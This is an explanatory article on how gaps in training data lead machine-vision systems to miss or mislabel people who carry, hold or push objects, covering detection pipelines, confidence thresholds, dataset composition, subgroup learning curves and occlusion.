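# Training-data gaps in machine vision: why systems misread people holding objects

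## How a vision system learns to recognise people, and what a data gap is

Machine vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as where a person is standing, what an object is, or whether the way ahead is clear. Driverless cars, mobile robots and many security cameras rely on it. Most current systems learn from a training set, a collection of example images labelled with the right answers, and they tend to work best on the people, objects and situations that are common in it. A training set has a coverage gap when it shows something too rarely, or in too few forms, for a system to learn it reliably. People who hold, carry or push things are a good case for studying these gaps because the things vary so much and many of them change the person's outline.

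A person carries a large cardboard box down a warehouse aisle towards a mobile robot. The box covers the person's chest, both arms and the lower half of the face. The robot has a second or two to stop, steer round the person or keep going. Its choice depends on a chain of programs, each working mainly from the previous one's output.

### From the image to the decision

The chain starts with the detector, which takes a camera image and returns a list of detections. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), each detection usually consists of a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class label, and a score for the model's confidence. In a conventional detector, the labels come from a fixed list called the label set. Suppose that in the warehouse the detector returns "carton" with a score of 0.81 and "person" with a score of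 0.46.

The system then drops every detection that scores below a fixed confidence threshold. Anyone who deploys a detector must choose this threshold, for instance 0.5, and the choice determines how many detections the system drops, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) explains. At 0.5, the system keeps the carton and drops the person.

A tracker then links detections from one frame to the next, which gives each object a history and a speed. Trackers also filter out some objects. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that finds whatever a short phrase names, in photographs or video. The model delays its video output by 15 frames, about half a second, and deletes a new track unless detections matched it in at least half of the frames in that window. This rule removes spurious objects, but it could also delete a real person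 whom the detector found in only one frame out of three.

Finally, a path predictor estimates where each tracked object is heading, and a planner chooses a movement that avoids it. Gupta, Gideon and colleagues built such a system for a robot that follows one chosen person in *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (2026). The system combines camera tracking with laser range readings, extends the person's last known path along the walking lanes on a map, and feeds the result to the obstacle-avoidance planner. The planners in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) revised their routes 10 or 30 times a second.

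In the warehouse, the robot's planner now has a carton to avoid but no person. A robot with a laser scanner would still detect something solid, so it might well stop in time. But cartons don't move on their own, and if the robot's predictor treats this one as stationary, the robot could head for the spot where the person is about to step.

*Pedestrians With Objects* (Bagwell, Das and O'Neal, 2021), a patent application from engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox, defines a "pedestrian object" as something attached to a pedestrian that changes the pedestrian's shape and whose path the pedestrian controls. The definition includes suitcases, umbrellas, large boxes and wheelchairs, but not dogs on leads. The proposed system marks out the person, the object and the two together, then passes all three regions to the vehicle's prediction and planning systems, because someone with a suitcase takes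 up more room and may move more slowly. The application gives no measured results.

### Training, testing and deployment

To train a detector, engineers feed it an image, compare its output with the boxes and labels that annotators supplied, calculate a single number for the total error, and adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this across the whole training set, usually many times. The detector learns to recognise people from whatever separates the regions labelled "person" from everything else in the images, because nobody gives it a written description. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) states that a warning system "can only warn about what its training data taught it to see". For example, if nearly all the regions labelled "person" show two arms, the detector may come to rely on visible arms to recognise a person.

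People decide what goes into a training set. For nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, expert drivers took two cars through Boston and Singapore, and the makers selected 1,000 scenes from the recordings. Annotators then labelled two frames per second in 23 categories (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*). The makers later assembled nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 images, by a different method. They chose about three quarters of the images because an existing detector was uncertain about them, with an emphasis on rare classes, night and bad weather, and sampled the rest uniformly. The second method finds more unusual cases, but neither method can include people the cars never passed.

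Engineers then score the detector on a test set of images they held back from training. The training and test sets often come from the same collection. In nuScenes, the two have the same mix of countries, rain and night, according to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020). Such a split is a fair check on whether a detector has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot expose a gap that both sets share. If the cars that recorded the images never passed anyone with a large box, no test image shows one, and a detector that fails on every such person can still score well.

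The weakness shows up when researchers test a detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) recounts an early test of this kind by Torralba and Efros, who found a large drop in performance for "car" and "person", two classes present in all the datasets they compared. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained one detector design on four datasets in turn and tested each version on all four. Performance again fell sharply between datasets of different types, and matching up differently named categories recovered only a little of the loss. They also asked 78 people whether pairs of images came from the same dataset, and 84% of the answers were right. Datasets therefore have a recognisable look, and a detector can come to depend on it.

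Another remedy is to collect the test images separately. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) did this, using random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The set holds 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object, according to Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better*, and leading systems' performance was 40–45% lower on it than on earlier benchmarks.

Very broad training data, along with better training methods, seems to have since removed most of the deficit that ObjectNet exposed. *Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a Meta model trained on 5.4 billion captioned images. The model scores 88.2% on the 113 ObjectNet classes that also occur in the older benchmark ImageNet, and 85.4% on ImageNet itself. It scores 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes, though choosing among more classes is harder in any case. A small detector that a robot maker trains on one narrow collection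 of images does not automatically benefit from this progress.

Conditions in deployment, when the system is used in its real setting, can differ from those in training and testing. This can affect path predictors as well as the detector. Researchers mostly evaluate path predictors on overhead video of pedestrians, whereas a robot has a forward-facing camera and must work out positions from noisy depth readings. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) calls this mismatch the "train-deploy pipeline gap".

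### Five kinds of coverage gap

Coverage gaps differ in what exactly is missing, and so in what would fill them. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Kind of gap | What the training set holds | Example with a held or pushed object |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No images of the thing | A person with a cello case on their back, where no training image shows one |
| Rare | A handful of images | A few people pushing prams among a million other labelled objects |
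| Single context | Many images, all alike in some respect | Open umbrellas, always in rain |
| Missing or merged label | Images, but no separate answer for them | A person pushing a trolley, with one "vehicle" box around both |
| No hard negatives | The target without its look-alikes | Handguns, but no phones or drills in a similar grip |

The simplest gap to demonstrate is the absence of an object from the training data. *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (2020) reports tests in which ten robotics researchers handed a robot everyday objects that were in none of its training datasets. Sometimes the detector did not find the object, and people moved it about in the hope that the robot would recognise it. No dataset can include every possible object. *From Superpixel to Human Shape Modelling for Carried Object Detection* (2018) concluded that models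 trained in advance on particular carried objects have limited use, since the type of object is usually unknown beforehand. Models that accept words in place of a fixed label set have weakened that conclusion. One of them, SAM 3, was trained on 4 million distinct phrases, but Carion and colleagues report that it still struggles with specialised concepts outside its training, such as aircraft types, especially in unusual kinds of imagery such as thermal images.

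Wheelchairs and strollers are rare in nuScenes. Its *data card nuScenes* lists 503 boxes for wheelchairs, or 0.04% of the total, and 1,072 for strollers, compared with 152,087 for barriers. With two labelled frames per second, a wheelchair user who stays in view for ten seconds accounts for about twenty boxes, so the 503 boxes could represent a few dozen people. Training reduces the total error across all categories, and mistakes on such a small category barely affect that total.

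Even a training set with many images of an object can have a gap. Boris Katz of MIT, one of ObjectNet's creators, told Axios that a robot ought to recognise a chair lying upside down on the floor and not call it a backpack. Photographs include plenty of chairs, but most are upright. If every umbrella in a training set appears in rain, the system can learn to use wet streets as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that set but isn't part of what the label means. The shortcut also improves scores on test images from the same source. This is one reason ObjectNet's creators, quoted in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019), recommend collecting training and test images separately.

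Missing labels are easy to overlook because the pictures are still in the dataset. Annotators of nuScenes marked wheelchairs, strollers and "personal mobility" devices. For the official detection task, *nuScenes* reduces 23 categories to 10 by merging similar ones and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, and it maps all three to "void". Scarcity does not fully explain which categories became void, since objects that people push or pull are also void despite having 24,605 boxes, while police officers count as pedestrians with only 727. A detector built for this task has no correct label to learn from for a wheelchair user, and its score does not drop when it misses one.

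Merging can also hide a person inside another category. Kitware's *MEVA Annotation Definitions*, the labelling rules for a surveillance dataset, treats motorcycles as vehicles and puts one box around rider and machine. *PMMA* (2026) notes that few public datasets distinguish pedestrians who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes, and offers a dataset with nine such categories.

Hard negatives are training examples of things that are easily mistaken for the target, labelled as not being the target. Carion and colleagues tested their effect by training versions of SAM 3 with different numbers of them per image. They scored how well each version judged whether an object was present, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.44 with no hard negatives, 0.62 with five and 0.68 with thirty. The score for locating objects that were present hardly changed. These hard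 negatives were phrases naming things that the image did not contain, which is not quite the same as showing a gun detector thousands of phones. Still, the result suggests that a model learns to recognise when an object is absent largely from examples that are labelled that way.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss is a person or object that is present but that the system does not detect, or does not recognise as what it is. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there. Engineers usually summarise the two errors with a pair of ratios:

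- recall = correct detections ÷ objects really present
- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections reported

Misses lower recall, and false alarms lower precision. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. The shared area must usually be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which deals with aircraft landing, requires 70%.

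Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms but increases misses. For example, *CAppleNet* (2026) presents a detector for the two ends of an apple. At a threshold of 0.15, it found 92% of them, and 11% of its reports were wrong. At 0.60, only 4% of its reports were wrong, but it found just 80% of the ends, and at 0.70 it found 69%. The developers chose 0.15 because a miss is worse than a false alarm on their sorting line. Similarly, for a robot working among people, a needless stop is better than a collision. The threshold is much harder to choose for a camera that looks for guns, because a miss may leave an armed attacker unnoticed and a false alarm may send armed police towards someone holding an umbrella.

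The trade-off between missed objects and false detections is steeper for unfamiliar concepts. SAM 3 multiplies each detection's own score by a separate score for whether the object is in the image at all. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) tested the model on unusual concepts. It responded to only 35.9% of those that were present, and correctly returned nothing for 99.6% of those that were absent. With the presence score fixed at one, so that the model always treated the object as present, it responded to 90.5% of the present concepts but correctly returned nothing for only 22.4% of the absent ones. Adjusting a cut-off trades one kind of error for the other, but suitable training can reduce the total. Further training brought the two figures to 98.2% and 86.7%, which no such setting could achieve.

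An operator cannot guarantee that a detector will catch everyone just by lowering the threshold. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes finding the threshold at which the detector misses the fewest foreground pedestrians in a validation set (images reserved for tuning), and never going above it. If the miss rate at that threshold is zero, the detector will miss no foreground pedestrians in that set, but the assurance doesn't extend to other images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that thresholds tuned on data resembling the training set guarantee no miss rate once conditions shift. It cites a detector that erred mostly by missing objects when its testers moved it to a different driving dataset. Similarly, if nobody in the validation set carries a box, the chosen threshold may still be too high to detect a person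 carrying one in a warehouse. Lowering the threshold also cannot recover a person for whom the detector produced no bounding box.

### What a coverage gap is not

Developers readily blame the data when a detector fails, often without checking whether they are right. *Gesture Recognition for Initiating Human-to-Robot Handovers* (2020) shows two errors by a robot detecting whether someone was offering it an object, a false alarm and a miss, and suggests that a small dataset that left out some scenarios may be responsible. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers left the larger dataset that could have tested it to future work.

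Poor light is a common alternative explanation and is hard to separate from missing data. *nuScenes* reports that on its night scenes, two camera-based detectors scored 55% and 58% below their overall level, and a laser-based one scored 36% below. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so darkness alone is unlikely to explain the laser-based detector's drop. The paper also notes that night scenes contain very few objects and that annotators find poorly visible ones harder to label. A badly placed camera is a separate problem from a coverage gap, because if a shelf blocks the view of the aisle, the image contains no person to recognise, whatever the training set held.

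The model's design also matters, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) argues that it contributes to uneven pedestrian detection. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) compared a general-purpose detector with a version that differed only in having pedestrian-specific adaptations. The adapted version did worse on unfamiliar datasets.

Other faults arise after detection. The robot in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* moved too cautiously around several people, and its developers responded by changing the movements that the predictor allowed for, leaving the detector alone. A planner that stops only for objects in its own lane might ignore a person whom the detector had labelled correctly with a score of 0.95. A guard may glance at a picture of an umbrella labelled "possible weapon" and call the police without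 looking again. A coverage gap may well have caused that false alarm, but more training images would not correct the guard's procedure.

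## How rarity in the training data becomes error

Rare cases have little effect on the total error in training, and a short calculation shows how little. Suppose an engineer sorts the training images into subgroups, such as people with empty hands, people carrying boxes and people in wheelchairs. The loss, which is the error score that training reduces, is then a weighted sum:

training loss = a₁L₁ + a₂L₂ + a₃L₃ + …

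Each L is the average loss within one subgroup, and each a is that subgroup's share of the training set. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write the expected error in deployment in the same form, but weight each subgroup by its share of the cases the system will encounter. The two sets of shares can differ widely. A hospital robot encounters far more wheelchair users than a car does on an ordinary street.

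If images of wheelchair users make up 0.1% of the training set, halving their average loss from 4 to 2 lowers the overall average loss by 0.002. If the average loss on all other images is 0.2, cutting that by 1% lowers the overall average by about the same amount. Each training step shifts the model's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the overall average fastest, so the wheelchair images have little influence on that direction unless small shifts would change their loss very steeply.

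A model won't necessarily fail on images that are rare in its training data. If it has spare capacity, it can fit the common images first and the rare ones later, provided the two don't require conflicting changes to the model. A large network may even memorise the rare images. But if those images are twenty frames of one wheelchair user, memorising them does little to help the network interpret images of other wheelchair users.

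### How an average hides a failure

Test scores also weight subgroups by size. In a test set of 9,900 ordinary cases and 100 rare ones, a detector that misses 2% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the rare ones misses 198 + 40 = 238 cases, or 2.38% overall. Cutting the miss rate on rare cases to 2% would lower the overall rate only to 2.00%. An update that halved the miss rate on ordinary cases to 1% but raised it on rare cases to 60% would lower the overall rate from 2.38% to 1.59%, which would look like clear progress.

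Ryu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DIALER*, cut individual objects out of the images in four driving datasets and sorted them into six classes. Cars made up 52–78% of the objects, depending on the dataset, and people 12–35%, while bicycles, motorcycles, buses and trucks each made up less than 10%. A compact model classified 88.8% of all objects correctly but labelled 41.0% of the trucks and 23.8% of the buses as cars.

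### When the commoner answer wins

Rarity also affects which answer a model gives when an image is ambiguous. Suppose 2% of people with bicycles and 1% of vehicles appear as the same blurred shape, and the training set has 50 times as many vehicles. For every 100 people with bicycles there are then 5,000 vehicles, so the shape appears on 2 of the people and 50 of the vehicles. A calibrated model, meaning one whose scores match how often its answers are right, gives "person with bicycle" a score of 2/52, or about 4%, even though the shape is twice as common among people with bicycles as among vehicles.

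That score is correct for the training set. On a cycle path where people with bicycles are as common as vehicles, the same shape should score 2/3, or 67%. Even on a road with the same mix as the training set, the most likely answer may not be the safest one to act on.

To overcome odds of 50 to 1, the image would have to fit the person more than 50 times as well as the vehicle. A sharp, close view may well do that, so class frequency should matter most for objects that are distant, dim or partly hidden. Real detectors don't follow this calculation exactly, because many score each class separately and their scores are often poorly calibrated. Still, the errors that Ryu and colleagues measured are in the direction it predicts. For each of the four rare classes, the model assigned between 18% and 42% of the objects to one of the two common classes. Resemblance also contributes, since a truck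 looks more like a car than a person does.

### Subgroup learning curves

How many more images would a neglected subgroup need? Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, describe the error on a subgroup with a learning curve:

subgroup error = A × n^(−b) + floor

Here n is the number of training examples from the subgroup, and A and b are constants that researchers estimate by training on samples of different sizes. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people carrying boxes after training on 100 images of them, the floor is 3%, and b is 0.5. With 400 images it would miss 21.5%, with 1,600 about 12%, and with 6,400 just under 8%. Each fourfold increase halves the part of the error above the floor, so the first few hundred images reduce the error far more than the same number added later.

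The number of images needed to reduce error depends heavily on the exponent b. Rolf and colleagues estimated b at about 0.5 for both subgroups in a test on small photographs of animals and vehicles. For photographs of skin lesions, they estimated 0.20 for patients aged 55 or over and 0.13 for younger ones. At 0.20, halving the error above the floor takes 32 times as many images. The researchers warn against reading the estimates too literally, because quite different values can fit the same results.

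Their version of the curve has an extra term for the size of the whole training set:

subgroup error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + floor

The first term shrinks only as examples from the subgroup itself (n_g) are added, while the second shrinks with examples from any subgroup (n). A detector might learn about heads and legs from images of other pedestrians, but not how a cello case changes someone's outline. In the test with animals and vehicles, the second term was close to zero, so images of one subgroup hardly helped with the other. With the skin photographs, images of older patients helped with younger ones, but images of younger patients helped little with older ones.

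A subgroup that varies a lot in appearance probably needs more images than a uniform one. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) points out that construction vehicles in nuScenes are both rare and varied, since the class includes excavators, bulldozers and cement mixers. Its detectors reached only about 9% on this class in average precision, a score that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Mobility aids may well pose the same difficulty, because a walking frame and a powered wheelchair look very different.

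### Bias, variance and noise

More training images reduce only some kinds of error. Chen and colleagues split the expected error on a subgroup into three parts. A thought experiment helps to explain them, in which someone trains the same detector 100 times, each time on a different training set of the same size from the same source, and then shows all 100 versions one picture of a person behind a box.

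| Part of the error | What it means | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | The 100 versions disagree, because each depends on the few examples it happened to get | Some versions had seen large boxes and some had not | More examples from the subgroup |
| Bias | The versions' majority answer differs from the best answer the image allows | A very small model that cannot represent both full and half-hidden outlines | A more flexible or better-suited model |
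| Noise | Even the best possible answer is sometimes wrong | The box hides the whole person | Further measurements, such as a second camera |

"Bias" here is a statistical term and doesn't imply prejudice. For right-or-wrong answers, the three parts don't simply add up, because disagreement among the versions reduces the error wherever the majority is wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore give the variance a negative sign in those cases.

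Variance is the easiest part of the error to measure, since a developer can retrain on resampled data and see how much the predictions change. Noise and bias are harder to measure because both depend on a comparison with the best possible classifier, which is typically unavailable, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes. But two models tested on the same data are subject to the same noise, so a developer can still compare their biases. A developer can also plot a learning curve of the error on a subgroup against its number of examples. If the error keeps falling as examples are added, more data is worth collecting. A flat curve suggests changing the model or the sensor, although the lowest achievable error is hard to estimate from small samples.

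Chen and colleagues tried the method on census records, hospital notes and book reviews. When they increased the census training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the difference between men's and women's rates of wrongly predicted low incomes fell by 40%. Their fitted curves implied that some difference would remain even with unlimited data, and their noise estimates were higher for men. But for the book reviews, they estimated that adding more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the difference.

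The hospital results show that the smallest group does not always have the highest error. The model predicted which intensive-care patients would die, and its error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, while White patients made up 70.8%.

None of these datasets contained images. The method also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones and have usable labels. The official nuScenes detection task has no label for wheelchair users, so the curve doesn't apply to them, no matter how many images a developer adds.

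### Dividing a training set among subgroups

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many images each subgroup should get. Rolf and colleagues studied this choice on five datasets, two of them image datasets. They held the size of the training set constant, varied one subgroup's share from none to all, and repeated each setting ten times.

In the test with animals and vehicles, the model classified pictures by whether they showed something that moves by air or by land. Birds and horses formed one subgroup, and planes and cars formed the other. The researchers set animals at 10% of the cases in use and trained on 10,000 images at a time. Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. For the skin photographs, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Between these extremes, overall error changed little, but the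 error on each subgroup changed considerably. A developer can therefore often give the subgroup with the highest error a larger share of the training images without raising overall error much.

They also derived the division that minimises the overall error, assuming that the exponent p is the same for every subgroup:

best share of a subgroup ∝ (γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

In this formula, γ is the subgroup's share of deployment cases, and σ² is the learning-curve constant that measures how much the subgroup depends on its own examples. Suppose people carrying large boxes are 1% of the people a robot meets, σ² is equal for everyone, and p is 0.5. Their best share of the training set is then about 4.5%. With 10,000 images, raising their share from 1% to 4.5% would cut the part of their error that depends on their own examples by about 53%, and raise the same part for everyone else by about 2%. If σ²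 were four times as large for people with boxes, their best share would be about 10.5%. So even a developer who cares only about average error should usually give rare cases a larger share of the training set than they have in deployment.

The constants are difficult to estimate in practice. Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot study with 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used the fitted curves to choose the mix for a larger collection that would minimise the error on whichever genre did worse. On average, the chosen mix beat both an equal split and the genres' natural proportions, without increasing the overall error. But across ten trials, the recommended share of history reviews in a collection of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A pilot can guide the next round of collection, but it shouldn't settle the design of a much larger dataset.

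Adding training data can even make a model worse. The skin-lesion collection combines several studies, and 7,401 of its 16,965 training images come from one of them, SONIC, whose training images all show benign lesions. Rolf and colleagues trained a model with and without SONIC and tested it on images from the other studies. It scored 0.890 with SONIC and 0.905 without, on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect.

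Whether a subgroup needs images of its own may depend on how a model already represents it. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models, training them further on data for a specific task. For each pair of subgroups, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, with one subgroup's share rising from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the set included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning set included none from that source.

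The distance between the two subgroups in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each image, consistently predicted these differences, whereas neither a subgroup's scarcity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it did. If the model already places two subgroups close together, examples of one can substitute for examples of the other. On this account, a system might need no special images of pedestrians with small rucksacks but many of people half hidden by boxes. Alloula and colleagues studied only two-way classification, and the effects were mostly modest. Measuring the distance also requires some images of the subgroup.

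### What web-scale training changed

Many vision systems now start from a model trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images. OpenAI's CLIP, an influential early example, learned to match pictures with their captions. Given a list of category names, it can choose the best match for a picture without training on that task, which is called zero-shot classification. This ability raised the hope that gaps in training data would stop mattering.

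Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, showed that rarity still mattered for the models of that time. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five web datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Each tenfold increase in examples of a concept improved performance by roughly the same amount, so going from 100 to 1,000 examples helped about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data.

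More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare, and mostly the same ones were rare in every dataset, so switching to another web crawl would not have helped much. The researchers then collected 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, though the gap seemed to narrow for larger models.

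*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) later found the same relationship in models trained on a collection of 400 million images, and added evidence that frequency is a cause. Showing a model the rare concepts more often raised its accuracy on them, with a negligible loss on common ones, even though it saw half as many samples in total. Developers may therefore be able to improve accuracy on rare concepts without collecting exponentially more images. Models still scored poorly on some frequent concepts, so frequency doesn't fully explain their errors.

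Adding training data also helps with rare things after it has stopped helping with common ones. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that scores on many standard Western-centred tests levelled off at 100 billion examples, while scores on tests of cultural diversity kept improving. Filters that discard supposedly low-quality images could reduce the cultural diversity of the training data.

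But web captions leave a lot out. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5–36% of image–caption pairs, depending on the dataset, the picture and caption shared none of the tested concepts. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that information people habitually omit from captions remains scarce however many captions a developer collects. Someone who posts a wedding photograph is unlikely to mention the guest holding a folded umbrella. CLIP is also less accurate at recognising objects in unusual pairings, even when the objects themselves are common (Qu and Xie, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, 2025).

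For open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user names, the evidence is more mixed. Researchers often test them on LVIS, a dataset that divides its 1,203 categories by number of training images into 405 frequent, 461 common and 337 rare ones (*LV-OSD*, 2026). According to *FlowOVD* (2026), the widely used detector Grounding DINO had an average precision of 27.4 overall but only 17.2 on rare categories, and the newer FlowOVD model reached 31.5 and 22.4. The detector in *ExpAlign* (2026) nearly closed the gap, with 37.1 overall and 36.2 on rare categories.

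These detectors had not trained on LVIS, and a category that is rare there may be common on the web. ExpAlign's result is therefore good evidence that broad training can cover what a hand-labelled dataset lacks, but weaker evidence about things that are rare everywhere. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) tested such things, using versions of Gemini and GPT-4 that are now well out of date. They detected 79–82% of products that are common online, but only 30–32% of specialised equipment with fewer than 500 images online. The 30–32% figure comes from just 100 test images.

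Some failures have little to do with rarity. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) examined how much detectors' results changed with the wording of a request. The most sensitive categories differed between detectors and were not all rare words or small objects. "Traffic light" was repeatedly among the most sensitive. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), every detector missed some real objects even at a confidence threshold of 0.1.

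Rarity can also cause false alarms. *DASH* (2025) looked for images that led vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to report objects that weren't there. The models made this mistake more often for rare objects than for those with tens of thousands of examples.

### Small models in cameras and robots

Many cameras and robots cannot run the largest models. Ryu and colleagues explain that privacy rules and limited bandwidth favour processing video near the camera, often on a few low-power chips that must handle each frame within milliseconds. Developers have therefore relied on small networks, which perform less well than large ones when the light, weather or camera angle changes.

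Small models can gain some of the benefits of web-scale training by imitating larger ones. The compact model that mistook trucks for cars has 21 million parameters. Its makers trained it to imitate a 7-billion-parameter model, using about 1.7 billion images. It was up to 16% more accurate overall than systems that repeatedly retrained a conventional small network on new video. Broad training improved average accuracy but left a large gap for the rare classes.

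A model's limited capacity can create a similar gap even when no class is rare. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 small models on a dataset with equal numbers of images in each of 100 classes. In one family of models, the smallest had 22,000 parameters and averaged 10% accuracy on its five worst classes, while the largest had 4.7 million and averaged 53%. In the terms used by Chen and colleagues, this looks like bias, and more images of the difficult classes might do little for the smallest model. The small and large models also failed on substantially different images, so a developer who installs a small model can't rely on tests of a large one.

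Specialising a broadly trained detector can make it worse at finding other objects. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) fine-tuned four detector designs on narrow sets of categories. All four improved on the new task but became worse at putting boxes around objects outside those sets. Two training methods reached the same accuracy on the new task but differed by more than 11 percentage points in the share of other objects they still covered. Among five runs of one method, the run with the highest accuracy on the new task covered the fewest other objects.

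## Why holding an object changes what a system sees

When someone picks up a large box, it adds corners to the body's outline and covers the chest, while the hands cover parts of the box. The detector may draw one rectangle around both, or split the person and the box in two. Posture and surroundings may also influence the label more than the object's own pixels do. A detector can be unprepared for these changes even if its training set contains many people and boxes.

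### The altered outline

Older pedestrian detectors relied heavily on the body's outline. The well-known histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) detector divides an image window into small cells and records the directions of the edges in each. A classifier then compares the pattern with what it learned from windows with and without pedestrians. In the doctoral thesis *Multiple object tracking with context awareness*, Leal-Taixé (2014) explains that the areas counting most towards "pedestrian" lie just outside the body's contour. If someone wears a rucksack or pushes a bicycle, the object fills some of those areas.

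Later detectors scored body parts separately, so a clearly visible head and shoulders could make up for hidden legs. But Leal-Taixé's thesis reports that detectors often registered people twice, and sometimes missed them completely, when they were carrying bags or pushing bicycles, trolleys or strollers. The thesis gives examples but no error rates. It appeared four years before a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle.

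Other researchers used the altered outline to find the carried objects. *From Superpixel to Human Shape Modelling for Carried Object Detection* describes several attempts. An early system called Backpack assumed that bodies are roughly symmetrical and that limbs swing regularly, and treated whatever broke both rules as a carried object. Javed and colleagues pointed out that a carried object also shifts the silhouette's apparent axis, so the system measured symmetry from the wrong line. They proposed measuring from a vertical line through the head instead. Damen and Hogg compared each walker with templates of people carrying nothing, seen from the same direction, and examined whatever didn't match.

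These methods struggle with an object held in front of the body, because it may not change the outline, and they can mistake a loose coat for a carried object. *From Superpixel to Human Shape Modelling for Carried Object Detection* therefore compared small patches inside the silhouette with a model of the body. The model's developers removed carried objects from the training examples so that anything unlike a person with empty hands would stand out. A pedestrian detector trained mostly on people with empty hands has a similar model of the body, but it may treat an unfamiliar shape as evidence that no person is there. The carried-object system couldn't correct such a miss, because it needed an ordinary person detector to find the person first.

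Mitzel and Leibe (2012), in *Taking Mobile Multi-Object Tracking to the Next Level*, noted that trackers of the time could follow only object categories that already had a trained detector. Their system instead used depth measurements from a stereo camera to separate and track solid objects first, whether or not it could identify them. It also built a 3D model of each object, which let it detect unusual shapes on a person's body, such as carried items. Mitzel and Leibe showed this in videos of busy pedestrian zones.

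### Hidden parts and misplaced boxes

A person and an object often hide parts of each other. *Learning to Detect Human-Object Interactions* (Chao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced HICO-DET, a dataset of 47,776 photographs in which annotators marked people and objects and labelled what each person was doing with the object. In 1,209 of 90,641 labelling tasks, or 1.3%, the annotators could infer the interaction but couldn't see the person or the object at all. For example, someone's body may completely hide the chair they are sitting on.

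Partial hiding is much more common. In *Diagnosing Rarity in Human-object Interaction Detection*, Kilickaya and Smeulders (2020) measured how it affected a standard detector on these photographs. Where the person's box and the object's box overlapped by less than 20%, the detector found 95% of the people and 84% of the objects. Where they overlapped more, it found only 66% of the people and 43% of the objects. Box overlap is a rough measure of hiding, since it doesn't show which of the two is in front. The detector also found 79% of objects that filled at least a fifth of the image but only 26% of smaller ones, and most things that fit in a hand are small.

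Newer systems still often fail when people are mostly hidden. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) tested how well three trackers sharing one detector recorded people crossing a line in videos of crowds. The trackers recorded 98.1–99.0% of crossings by clearly visible people but only 38.9–46.7% of those by mostly hidden people. This doesn't directly show how often a detector misses someone behind a box, because the videos show crowds and a tracker can lose someone the detector found. The drop is still a reason for concern about any robot that relies on a single camera.

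Even when the detector finds everything, it has to separate one thing from the next. Detectors often propose several boxes for one person, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. Suppose a person seen from the side fills a box 60 cm wide, and the person and a trolley together fill a box 150 cm wide and equally high. The shared area is 40% of the total area the boxes cover. If the clean-up step deletes only boxes that overlap by more than 50%, it keeps both, and the tracker may count two people.

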